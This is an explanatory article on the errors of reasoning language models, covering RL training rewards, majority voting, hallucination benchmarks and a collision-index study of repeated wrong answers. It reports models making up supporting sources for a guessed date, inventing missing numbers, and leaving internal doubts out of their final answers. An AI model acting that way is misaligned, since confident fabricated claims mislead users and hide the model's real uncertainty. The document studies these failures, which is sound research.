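# Systematic and confidently argued errors in reasoning models

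## The claim about reasoning models' errors and the terms needed to test it

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes a long stretch of intermediate text, called its *chain of thought* or reasoning trace, before giving its final answer. An ordinary language model also produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but usually starts answering immediately. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and other developers soon followed. Reasoning models make fewer mistakes than their predecessors on many tasks, especially in mathematics and programming.

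Reasoning models still make errors, and a common worry is that the remaining ones are worse. On this view, the model gives the same wrong answer every time, sounds sure of it and argues well for it, so people and automatic checks fail to catch it. Some of these claims could be true while others are false.

### How training produces a reasoning model

The chain of thought began as a prompting technique. In 2022, researchers found that language models did better on simple logic and maths problems if the prompt included written-out reasoning or just asked the model to go step by step (*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Quanta Magazine, 2026). Developers have trained reasoning models to work step by step without such a prompt.

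*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one training recipe whose core is reinforcement learning. The model produces responses, a rule scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. DeepSeek used questions whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a single result or coding tasks with test cases. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. A response earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the chain and the answer in the right format. Neither reward measured whether the reasoning was correct, so a chain with a faulty step could still earn both if it was correctly formatted and led to the right answer. The position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) stresses that this kind of training does not guarantee a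 correct trace.

The algorithm then compares each response with the rest of its group. If $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, its "advantage" is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

and the update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 are correct, and leave the format reward aside. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

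*Abstention*, which means declining to answer (for instance with "I don't know"), scores zero under this rule, the same as a false answer. A guess sometimes scores one, so the rule never favours abstaining over guessing. If all 16 responses are wrong, as when the model repeats one false answer 16 times, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the question doesn't push the model toward or away from any answer. Training on other questions may still fix the mistake indirectly, and the finished DeepSeek-R1 also went through stages that used example responses and learned reward models. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes training on examples followed by reinforcement learning as the dominant recipe.

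A trained model can give different responses to the same question. At each step the model assigns a score to every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. A complete response drawn this way is a *sample*. The *temperature* controls how random the draw is. The software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a temperature near zero nearly always yields the top-scoring token, and a higher one gives low-scoring tokens more of a chance. Many reasoning models also have a *thinking budget*, a setting that limits the length of the chain or encourages a longer one.

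### Learned responses and search

Beren Millidge's essay *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization* draws a distinction that helps explain what the chain adds. *Amortized* computation does the work in advance. Training fits a function that maps questions to answers, and answering a new question then takes little compute, just a pass through that function. Direct computation, or *search*, generates candidate solutions and compares them after the question arrives, as a chess program explores moves and replies before it picks one.

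A model that answers at once sits near the amortized end. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that a long chain of thought moves it toward search. They note that published solutions to hard problems leave out the failed attempts, so a model that imitates textbooks learns what finished proofs look like but little about how to find them. In a long chain of thought, the model does some of this search by trying an approach, evaluating it, dropping it and returning to an earlier point, all in one stream of text.

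Search of this sort needs a way to evaluate the candidates. Millidge points out that practical systems are usually hybrids. In the Go program AlphaGo, the search starts from a learned guess and uses a learned estimate of value so it doesn't have to play every line to the end. The rules of Go determine who has won, but a reasoning model answering a factual question without tools has no such external check, because the same weights produce the initial guess, supply the facts and evaluate the answer.

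In an invented example, someone asks a model how old an architect was when a bridge opened. The bridge opened in 1912 and the architect was born in 1847, so the answer is 65, but the model has learned 1874 as the birth year. If it answers at once, it might give any number of plausible ages. With a chain of thought, it recalls 1874, subtracts, gets 38, checks the subtraction and gets 38 again. The check removes careless slips but doesn't correct the birth year, because it tests only the subtraction. Every sample that starts from 1874 and subtracts correctly ends at 38.

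This needn't happen. If the model recalls a different birth year in each sample, careful subtraction gives a different wrong age each time. Other facts in the chain may also expose a false birth year, for example if it implies that the architect was six when he or she won a prize in 1880. Whether chains often lead to corrections like this is an empirical question. Hu and colleagues describe reflection in the chain as largely confirmatory. If that is right, correction is the less likely outcome.

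Some researchers reject the view that reasoning models search for answers. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that the models do something closer to "approximate retrieval" from their training data, and that the chain makes a useful retrieval more likely, whatever its words mean. Either account could explain repeated errors, since a chain that keeps steering retrieval to the same stored falsehood would repeat it as reliably as a search from a false premise. The dispute matters more to anyone who wants to read the chain as a record of why the model went wrong.

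### The argument in steps

The worry about the remaining errors can be stated as an argument, reconstructed here from parts that different authors supply.

1. Reasoning makes a model settle on one answer, so that repeated samples agree more.
2. If the reasoning rests on a false premise, the samples settle on the same false answer.
3. The chain adds confidence in that answer and arguments for it.
4. People and automatic detectors rely on disagreement and hesitation to find errors.
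5. So the errors that remain are harder to catch.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) argues that reasoning makes errors more consistent as well as more confident, and that repeated sampling fails when the samples make the same error. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is a source for the part about arguments. It warns that the structured, coherent output of reasoning models makes false content look more credible and harder for users to spot. The false premise in step 2 comes from the search picture.

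Each step can fail. Step 1 might fail because a longer chain has more places to take a random wrong turn, so samples might drift apart. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separates the two possibilities by splitting error into bias, a constant lean toward a wrong answer, and variance, the scatter between samples. Step 2 fails if the false premise changes from sample to sample. Step 3 might have the opposite effect, since a response that states "born in 1874" gives the reader a claim to look up, which a bare "38" does not. Step 4 is true of some detectors and false of others. For example, when a program runs the model's code against tests, the result doesn't depend on how sure the model sounded.

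The conclusion also applies only to each remaining error, not to the total number that go uncaught. In a hypothetical example, a model makes 20 errors in 100 answers and a checker catches 15, so 5 go uncaught. If a reasoning model makes only 8 errors but the checker catches just 2, 6 go uncaught and the user is slightly worse off. If it makes 4 and the checker catches 1, only 3 go uncaught. The number of errors and the difficulty of catching them therefore need separate measurements.

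### How majority voting depends on the wrong answers

Step 4 mentions disagreement because one of the most common ways to improve a model's answers depends on it. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed sampling many chains of thought and returning the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. They named the method *self-consistency*. A plainer name is "majority vote", though the winning answer needs only more votes than any other. The method relies on the hypothesis that different sound lines of reasoning should reach the one correct answer, while mistaken ones are less likely to reach the *same* wrong answer.

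Go back to the architect and draw eight samples. Three of them give the correct age, 65.

Suppose the five wrong samples give 38, 41, 52, 57 and 70. The correct answer, 65, then wins with three votes against one for each rival, even though most of the samples are wrong. If all five wrong samples instead give 38, then 38 wins five to three. A sample picked at random has a 37.5% chance of being correct in both cases, so the vote changes only because the wrong answers are spread differently.

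In between, the result depends on the size of the largest group of identical wrong answers. If no wrong answer appears more than twice, 65 still wins. Three identical wrong answers tie with it, and four or more beat it. Althoubi notes that the pattern of wrong answers determines the result only when a minority of samples, here one to three of the eight, are correct. When most samples are correct, the vote is right under almost any distribution of errors, and when none are correct, it is wrong under all of them.

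Drawing more samples doesn't remove the problem, because the vote converges on whatever answer the model gives most often. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the favourable case, in which a model is right only 30% of the time but the correct answer still wins the vote because the wrong answers are diverse. If the same model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, drawing more samples makes that answer more likely to win.

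The level of agreement is also misleading. The correct answer won with three of eight votes in the scattered case, while the wrong answer won with five of eight in the concentrated case, so anyone who treats agreement as a sign of reliability would trust the wrong answer more.

### Five properties of an error

Reasoning models' errors can be frequent, consistent, confident, well argued or hard to detect. They can have any of these properties without the others, but people who worry about these errors tend not to distinguish between the five.

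*Frequent* describes a model's record over a set of questions. This property drew public attention in April 2025, when OpenAI published figures for its reasoning model o3. The usual measure is the *hallucination rate*, the share of questions a model answers falsely, which depends on the denominator. A model that gets 60 questions in 100 right, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20 has a rate of 20% of all questions, 25% of those it attempted and 50% of those it did not get right. A model can be wrong often and still give a different answer each time, with hesitation and no explanation.

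An error is *consistent* if the model repeats it when asked the same question again. A wrong answer that appears in every sample is a *self-consistent error* (a confusing name, since these errors defeat the self-consistency method). An error can be consistent without being confident. For example, a model might answer "perhaps 38, but I'm not sure" eight times out of eight.

A model can also be confident without being consistent. It could answer 38 in one sample and 52 in the next to the same question, with a stated certainty of 95% both times. Researchers measure confidence from the model's stated certainty or from the probabilities it assigns to its own words. A model is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

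An error is *well argued* if the text around it gives a reader plausible reasons to accept it. A well-argued error can be stated with low confidence. The subtraction from 1874 is correct, and it would remain correct if the model added that it doubted the year. An error can also be confident without being argued, for example if the model flatly states "38" without giving any reasons.

*Hard to detect* is a different kind of term, because it depends on how someone looks for the error. If all eight samples give the same wrong birth year for the architect, comparing them will not reveal the error, however confident or tentative the wording, but checking a reference book will. A reader with nothing to check against may miss a single hesitant wrong guess about an obscure person, even though a second sample would have contradicted it.

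## Whether reasoning raises the rate of false statements

The best-known evidence that reasoning models make more false statements comes from PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about publicly available facts on people. In the system card (a safety report that accompanies a release) for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported that o3 answered 59% of the questions correctly and hallucinated on 33%. That hallucination rate was about twice the 16% of the older o1, which answered 47% correctly. o4-mini answered 36% correctly and hallucinated on 48%.

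Each model's two figures add up to less than 100%. OpenAI doesn't label the remainder, but it is presumably the questions the model declined to answer. If so, each model has the following hallucination rates under the three possible denominators.

| PersonQA | Right | Wrong (of all) | Declined | Wrong, of attempted | Wrong, of those not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% | 30% |
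| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% | 75% |

The ranking of the three models depends on how the rate of false answers is calculated. o4-mini has the highest rate as a share of all questions and of attempted questions, but o3 has the highest rate as a share of the questions it did not answer correctly, because it rarely declined to answer.

OpenAI's explanation was that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which produces more correct claims and more false ones. The figures fit this. Judging only by the totals, o3 answered 29 more questions per hundred than o1, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. It was therefore right on 41% of the additional answers, against 75% for the questions o1 attempted. One would expect such a gap if o1 had been declining the harder questions. The change was smaller on SimpleQA, a public set of about four thousand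 short factual questions. There, o1 got 47% right and 44% wrong, while o3 got 49% right and 51% wrong and almost never abstained.

The comparison shows that o3 guessed more than its predecessor, o1, and OpenAI wrote that the cause needed more research. Because both are reasoning models, the comparison can't show how reasoning affects the error rate.

### Why scoring rewards a guess

Five months later, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compared two more reasoning models on SimpleQA. o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy alone would place o4-mini higher, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

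The page summarises research by Adam Kalai and colleagues, who argue that such leaderboards are one reason why hallucinations persist. A guess at an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing pays, just as it did in DeepSeek-R1's training. To change this, a scoring rule has to charge for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-k$, then guessing with a chance $p$ of being right pays only when

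$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. With a penalty of $k=1$, it should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong, and with $k=3$, only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want the main leaderboards to use such penalties, since a few specialised hallucination tests have little influence next to hundreds of benchmarks that reward guessing.

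Their account also covers an earlier stage of training, when a model learns by predicting text. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern that the model could learn from other examples, so some false guesses are to be expected. The way answers are scored then explains why later training doesn't remove these errors. Neither cause is specific to reasoning models.

### Longer thinking in the same model

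A better test of reasoning keeps the model fixed and varies how long it thinks. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models this way in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. The models had to answer from memory, without search or other tools. They were given 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric, which reflects what people commonly want to know, and 824 from FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts (for example, which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died).

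Some models have a setting for reasoning effort or a thinking budget. For the others, the researchers appended the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop thinking. They told most models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They left this instruction out for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because both declined more than 80% of the questions when given it. The hallucination figures below are shares of all questions.

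More reasoning did little to improve accuracy. o4-mini produced more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, but its accuracy stayed almost the same on all three benchmarks. The main exception was Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when the budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, largely because the smallest budgets cut their reasoning short.

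Hallucination rates changed more, and mostly rose. On SimpleQA, the rate rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose by over 5 points on every benchmark. The rate fell for Grok-3 mini, by 4.4 points on SimpleQA, 8.0 on FACTS Parametric and 1.7 on FRAMES. It also fell for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, by 12 points on SimpleQA and around 8 on the others. The remaining models showed no consistent trend.

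To find out where the changes came from, Zhao and colleagues compared each model's responses to the same question at two thinking lengths and examined the pairs in which only one response was false. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new false answers were on questions the model had declined when it thought less. The share was above 85% on the other two benchmarks. Where false answers decreased, the models had mostly switched to declining. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a false answer on SimpleQA, it declined in 93.1% of cases and answered correctly in the rest. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B declined in 88.8% of such cases.

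Thinking length changed how often these models answered far more than it changed what they got right. It is still unexplained why more thinking makes some models answer more often and others less often. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, part of the rise looks like an artefact of the smallest budget. For example, when asked for the amount of a particular bail bond, the model ran out of tokens at 256 and declined to answer, but at 512 it finished its reasoning and confidently gave a wrong figure.

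Zhao and colleagues also read the reasoning chains of gpt-oss-20b. In one example, the question is when a researcher received an honour. With little thinking, the model weighs a few possibilities and declines to answer, but with more it moves from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, citing a CV and a list of fellows that it cannot consult. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek support for what one already believes.

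To support the example, they measured how far into the chain the final answer first appeared. Among wrong SimpleQA answers, this was 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, it fell from 68.2% to 26.3%. The longer chains also repeated the answer more often after that point, frequently with invented details.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The high-effort chains were more than eight times as long on average. If that ratio also held for wrong answers, the false answer appeared after about three times as many tokens at high effort, even though it came 17% of the way through the chain rather than 46%. The sets of wrong answers also differ, since the high-effort set includes many questions the model had previously declined to answer. The measurement does show that most of a longer chain comes after the false answer has appeared, and that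 the model spends much of the remaining text returning to it. The researchers don't report how often invented support turned a refusal into an answer.

Using the additional computation for a majority vote instead reduced hallucinations in all five models that Zhao and colleagues tested this way. For GPT-5 mini, going from one sample to 15 reduced them by 8 points. Most of the reduction again came from abstention. In over 70% of the cases in which the vote removed a false answer from GPT-5 mini or o3-mini, the model declined to answer rather than giving a correct answer.

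### Thinking switched on and off

Zhao and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking at all in six models that offer both modes. The table gives the SimpleQA results, first without thinking and then with a modest amount. The last two columns are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers.

| SimpleQA, off → on | Wrong (of all) | Declined | Wrong, of attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
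| GPT-5 | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55% → 44% | 55% → 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.4% → 40.6% | 3% → 37% | 85% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58% → 30% | 70% → 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.5% → 46.3% | 40% → 28% | 62% → 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19% → 67% | 95% → 90% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.6% → 33.1% | 47% → 64% | 92% → 91% |

Thinking lowered the hallucination rate in four of the six models. The rate rose in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, which declined fewer questions with thinking and were wrong about as often when they answered. Claude's two-point increase among attempted questions is the only increase in the last column, and the researchers gave Claude a different prompt in each mode. On FRAMES, which requires models to combine facts, four of the six again hallucinated less with thinking. GPT-5's hallucination rate rose from 10.4% to 15.4%, but its accuracy also rose, from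 14.6% to 64.9%, because without thinking it had declined three quarters of the questions.

GPT-5 shows why the effect of turning thinking on should be measured separately from the effect of adding more. On SimpleQA, its hallucination rate fell from 24.5% without thinking to 14.9% with a little, then rose by about 9 points with a lot. That final rate was roughly the same as without thinking, but the model gave about twice as many correct answers. Reasoning therefore appears to increase hallucination in GPT-5 if a study only varies the amount of thinking, and to reduce it if the study only compares thinking on with thinking off.

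### Why thinking can't supply a missing fact

Zhao and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the flat accuracy. They consider *arbitrary facts*, which a model can't infer from anything else it knows. For a question $c$, the correct answer $A$ is equally likely to be any of $m$ candidates. Training may or may not have left some trace of $A$ in the model $\hat p$. At answering time, the model produces a transcript $T$, which can be one long chain of thought or many samples, and a final answer $\hat R$ comes out of the transcript. Everything in the transcript comes from the model, so information about the correct answer can only travel along the path

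$$A \longrightarrow \hat p \longrightarrow T \longrightarrow \hat R.$$

Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one quantity narrows down another. A standard theorem holds that it can't increase along such a path:

$$I(A;\hat R \mid c) \;\le\; I(A;T \mid c) \;\le\; I(A;\hat p \mid c).$$

The final answer therefore contains no more information about the truth than the trained model did. A second standard result, Fano's inequality, turns this into a minimum error rate:

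$$\Pr[\hat R \ne A \mid c] \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{I(A;\hat p \mid c) + \log 2}{\log m}.$$

For a birthday the model never saw in training, $I = 0$ and $m = 365$, so the formula gives an error rate of at least 88%. This bound is loose, since blind guessing would be wrong 99.7% of the time. No thinking budget or majority vote can bring the error rate below 88%.

The theorem counts an abstention as an error and does not address how often a model abstains. The hallucination rate is the share of questions answered multiplied by the share of those answers that are wrong. The theorem keeps accuracy from rising, so if a longer reasoning chain makes the model answer more questions, the additional answers must be false. Experiments have to show whether longer chains have this effect.

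It also applies only where the model lacks the fact. GPT-5 doubled its SimpleQA accuracy when it was allowed to think, so its weights must have held many answers that it failed to produce without thinking. The researchers call such cases compute-limited, and those where the model lacks the fact information-limited. They tested the difference with GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of questions about hard-to-find facts. With a search tool, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut hallucinations from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly twenty times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the hallucination rate by over 10 percentage points.

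### What training contributes

Changing the thinking budget doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't show how reasoning training affected the model's factual answers. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, an easier set of trivia questions. They grouped the models by training method. Some had supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) followed by reinforcement learning, and others had only one of the two.

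The four models trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning improved on both benchmarks, by 0.6 to 4.7 points on SimpleQA and 2.2 to 4.0 on TriviaQA. The three trained with reinforcement learning alone lost 5.6 to 29.9 points on TriviaQA. The five trained with fine-tuning alone lost 0.4 to 9.6 points on the average of the two benchmarks. Yao and colleagues connect the losses to two behaviors: repeating the same flawed idea in different words, and giving a final answer that doesn't match the preceding chain of reasoning. They found the second behavior in the models trained with reinforcement learning alone, and it has little to do with knowledge of the facts.

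Yao and colleagues measured only accuracy, although they write about hallucination. They count an abstention as a failure, so a model that guesses more would look better. For Qwen3-32B, one of the four successes, they compared a single model with thinking on and off, which doesn't test the effect of training.

In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, Li and Ng (2025) compared models before and after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long chains of thought, and found much higher hallucination rates afterwards on three benchmarks. One of their pairs was DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, whose SimpleQA score rose from 23.8% to 28.5% in Yao and colleagues' tests. Hu and colleagues present this as an open dispute about whether the full training recipe helps. Both findings can be true, because a model that declines to answer less often can give more correct answers and more false ones,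 as o3 did.

Li and Ng also propose a mechanism. When only the final answer earns a reward and right answers are rare, the updates to the model are noisy, and the model has to keep its guesses varied to find a right answer. They argue that both effects push the model toward wrong answers.

Reinforcement learning and reasoning are usually introduced together, so their effects are hard to separate. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) separates them in a small experiment on tool hallucination, where a model makes up a tool or calls one that doesn't fit the task. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct twice with the same data, reward and settings. In one run the model called tools directly, and in the other it had to write out its thinking first. On one of the two measures, tool hallucination rose from 34.8% to 41.4% without the thinking step and to 90.2% with it. This is the strongest sign in the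 literature that the reasoning step itself can do harm during training. However, the experiment covers only tool calls by a single 7-billion-parameter model, and the thinking run also earned a higher reward (0.45 against 0.28), so the model had learned more of whatever the reward encouraged.

The effect on abstention is better documented. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as posed, for example because they rest on a false premise or leave out a necessary detail. Such a question might ask how much medicine to give a dog, and state the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They also abstained less on maths problems with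 missing information, where they often invented the missing numbers and solved the resulting problem.

When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's thinking budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions went up, but its abstention stayed level on one set of maths problems and got worse on another. They got mixed results when they changed the effort setting of OpenAI's o1. The reasoning chains often included doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

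Two features of AbstentionBench limit how far the 24% generalises. Both reasoning models were trained on examples of long chains of thought, without reinforcement learning of their own, a method that also did badly in Yao and colleagues' comparison. And instructing models to abstain in the situations that call for it raised abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models, so part of the deficit is a default that users can change. However, Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the versions of Tülu 3 that its developers published after each training stage. The first two stages improved abstention in most situations, but the last, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, made it worse. This is consistent with a reward that gives no credit for "I don't know".

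### Mixed results in 2026

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, built over 60,000 names for things that don't exist, such as "levamisole dermatitis", and asked models about them. Any answer other than an abstention is therefore false, so the hallucination rate measures only willingness to answer. When asked what invented technical terms mean, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answered 67% of the time, and gpt-oss-20b at low effort answered 55% of the time. Most of the non-reasoning models of modest size answered far less often, including Llama 3.1 8B at 26% and Qwen 2.5 7B at 11%, but Gemma 3 12B, another non-reasoning model, reached 87%. None of the reasoning models had a matched non-reasoning counterpart, so differences between developers could account for the whole gap.

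In Jung and Gonen's experiment, more thinking lowered the rate. At medium effort, gpt-oss-20b explained 41% of the invented terms and made up a date of origin for 31%, compared with 55% for both with less thinking. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the same model hallucinated more on SimpleQA as its thinking grew. The kind of question may matter, since a model that thinks longer could notice that an invented name is unfamiliar but not that it is wrong about an obscure real one. The opposite results could also come from the method, because Jung and Gonen counted only finished responses, and at higher effort the model frequently ran past the token limit without answering.

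*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) describes small simulated worlds to models and asks about their contents, so the models don't need to remember facts and a program can mark every claim as true or false. In grid worlds with rooms, doors and spreading fire, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 4.8% of the questions with reasoning disabled, 5.0% at low and medium effort, and 4.8% at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate rose slightly, from 7.2% without thinking to 8.1% with maximum thinking. The increase was concentrated in questions about what would happen next, where its error rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1%. Liu and colleagues suspect that a longer chain of reasoning gives the model more opportunities to invent an intermediate state.

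In chess, thinking had the opposite effect, lowering GPT-5.5's rate of false statements from 48.3% to 0.3%. The model has to track moves and work out their consequences by exact rules, and a chain of thought gives it room to do that.

The third setting used long logs of terminal commands. Even at low effort, thinking raised GPT-5.5's overall accuracy from 86.4% to 94.9%. The exception was questions whose correct answer was that the log doesn't settle the matter. GPT-5.5 got 80.8% of these right without thinking, and between 76.9% and 84.3% with it, depending on the effort level. Liu and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that reasoning interferes with abstention. But there were only about a hundred such questions, so most of those scores differ from the score without thinking by three or four answers, too few to support much of a conclusion. It is safer to say that thinking corrected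 nearly all the other errors but left accuracy on these questions about the same.

### The latest rates, and what drives them

The most current figures come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the formula above with $k=1$. At launch in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best reached 4.8. By early September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43.

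The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so comparing it with SimpleQA or PersonQA figures can mislead. Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort answered 67% of the questions correctly and scored 43, which implies about 24 wrong answers per hundred questions and a hallucination rate of about 73%. A low rate is evidence of caution rather than knowledge. The lowest on the same page, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model without reasoning that declined to answer nearly every question it didn't know.

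The rate can vary widely between models. At maximum effort, OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that accuracy did not fall. Earlier in the year, Google's rate had dropped by 38 points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. The closest thing to a same-model comparison is GPT-6 Astra's main score, which was 44 at high effort and 43 at the next level up, a negligible difference.

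These changes in the error rate between successive reasoning models are much larger than most of those produced by adjusting thinking length, and they go in both directions. Training is therefore the most likely cause of the well-known increases, including the one from o1 to o3, and developers can reverse them without giving up reasoning. Training mainly changed how willing the models were to guess, and the wrong answers came largely from questions that a more cautious model would have declined.

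The length of a model's thinking also affects its willingness to answer. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, gpt-oss-20b's hallucination rate on SimpleQA rose by 25 points when it thought for longer, although its weights stayed the same. But the direction of the effect varies by model and type of question, and models usually do better with reasoning than with no thinking at all. There is little evidence that reasoning makes a model wrong more often *when it answers*, and it comes mainly from Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions in the grid worlds and the tool calls in *The Reasoning Trap*. On plain factual questions, the share of attempted answers that were wrong fell or stayed about level in all six models that Zhao and colleagues tested with thinking on and off.

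## Whether wrong answers settle on the same value

A model that is wrong less often may still give the same wrong answer repeatedly. As the architect example showed, a majority vote can still pick the right answer when five of eight answers are wrong if the wrong answers all differ, but not if they are identical. Measuring this requires a number that depends only on how the wrong answers are spread.

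### The collision index

Althoubi uses the *collision index*, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the samples for one question are identical. If a model gives $n$ wrong answers to a question, and $n_a$ of them are the particular answer $a$, then

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

The denominator counts all ordered pairs of wrong samples, and the numerator counts the pairs whose answers match. Five wrong samples make 20 ordered pairs. If all five answers differ, no pair matches and $C = 0$. If three samples give 38 and two give 41, then $3 \times 2 + 2 \times 1 = 8$ pairs match and $C = 0.4$. If all five give 38, every pair matches and $C = 1$.

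The index $C$ can be calculated only for questions with at least two wrong answers, so it excludes a question that the model gets wrong once in eight tries. It can equal 1 even when most samples are correct, as with six correct samples and two identical wrong ones. A self-consistent error, however, requires every sample to be wrong.

### One set of weights, with thinking on and off

To isolate the effect of reasoning, Althoubi used Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. A flag in the prompt template switches thinking on or off without changing the weights. Althoubi drew eight samples per problem in each mode from the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions, with the same sampling settings and grader.

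The five benchmarks contain 1,171 problems. MATH-500, AMC and AIME have competition mathematics problems with open-ended answers. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options, and MMLU-Pro has questions with ten. The study has 74,944 samples, including those from four models in two other families.

The table shows the average collision index without and with thinking. The "shared" columns include only problems on which the model made at least two errors in each mode.

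| Benchmark | Qwen3 size | All problems, off → on | Shared problems, off → on | Number shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.379 → 0.509 | 0.374 → 0.457 | 21 |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.297 → 0.487 | 0.297 → 0.453 | 19 |
| AIME | 8B | 0.141 → 0.263 | 0.130 → 0.263 | 28 |
| AIME | 32B | 0.096 → 0.193 | 0.099 → 0.193 | 28 |
| AMC | 8B | 0.218 → 0.253 | 0.139 → 0.274 | 12 |
| AMC | 32B | 0.163 → 0.594 | too few | 7 |
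| GPQA-Diamond | 8B | 0.650 → 0.771 | 0.642 → 0.771 | 94 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32B | 0.609 → 0.744 | 0.649 → 0.746 | 77 |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.601 → 0.748 | 0.620 → 0.744 | 60 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.590 → 0.771 | 0.678 → 0.766 | 47 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. The multiple-choice values are high partly because there are few wrong options. A model that picked at random among GPQA's three wrong options would score about 0.33.

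The shared columns are needed because thinking changes which problems a model gets wrong. On MATH-500, the 8B model made at least two errors on 117 problems without thinking and on only 25 with it. Those 25 are presumably harder, and a hard problem may have one wrong answer that the model tends to reach in either mode. The average index could then rise even if thinking didn't change it on any single problem. On the shared problems, the index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough data, by a median of 0.124.

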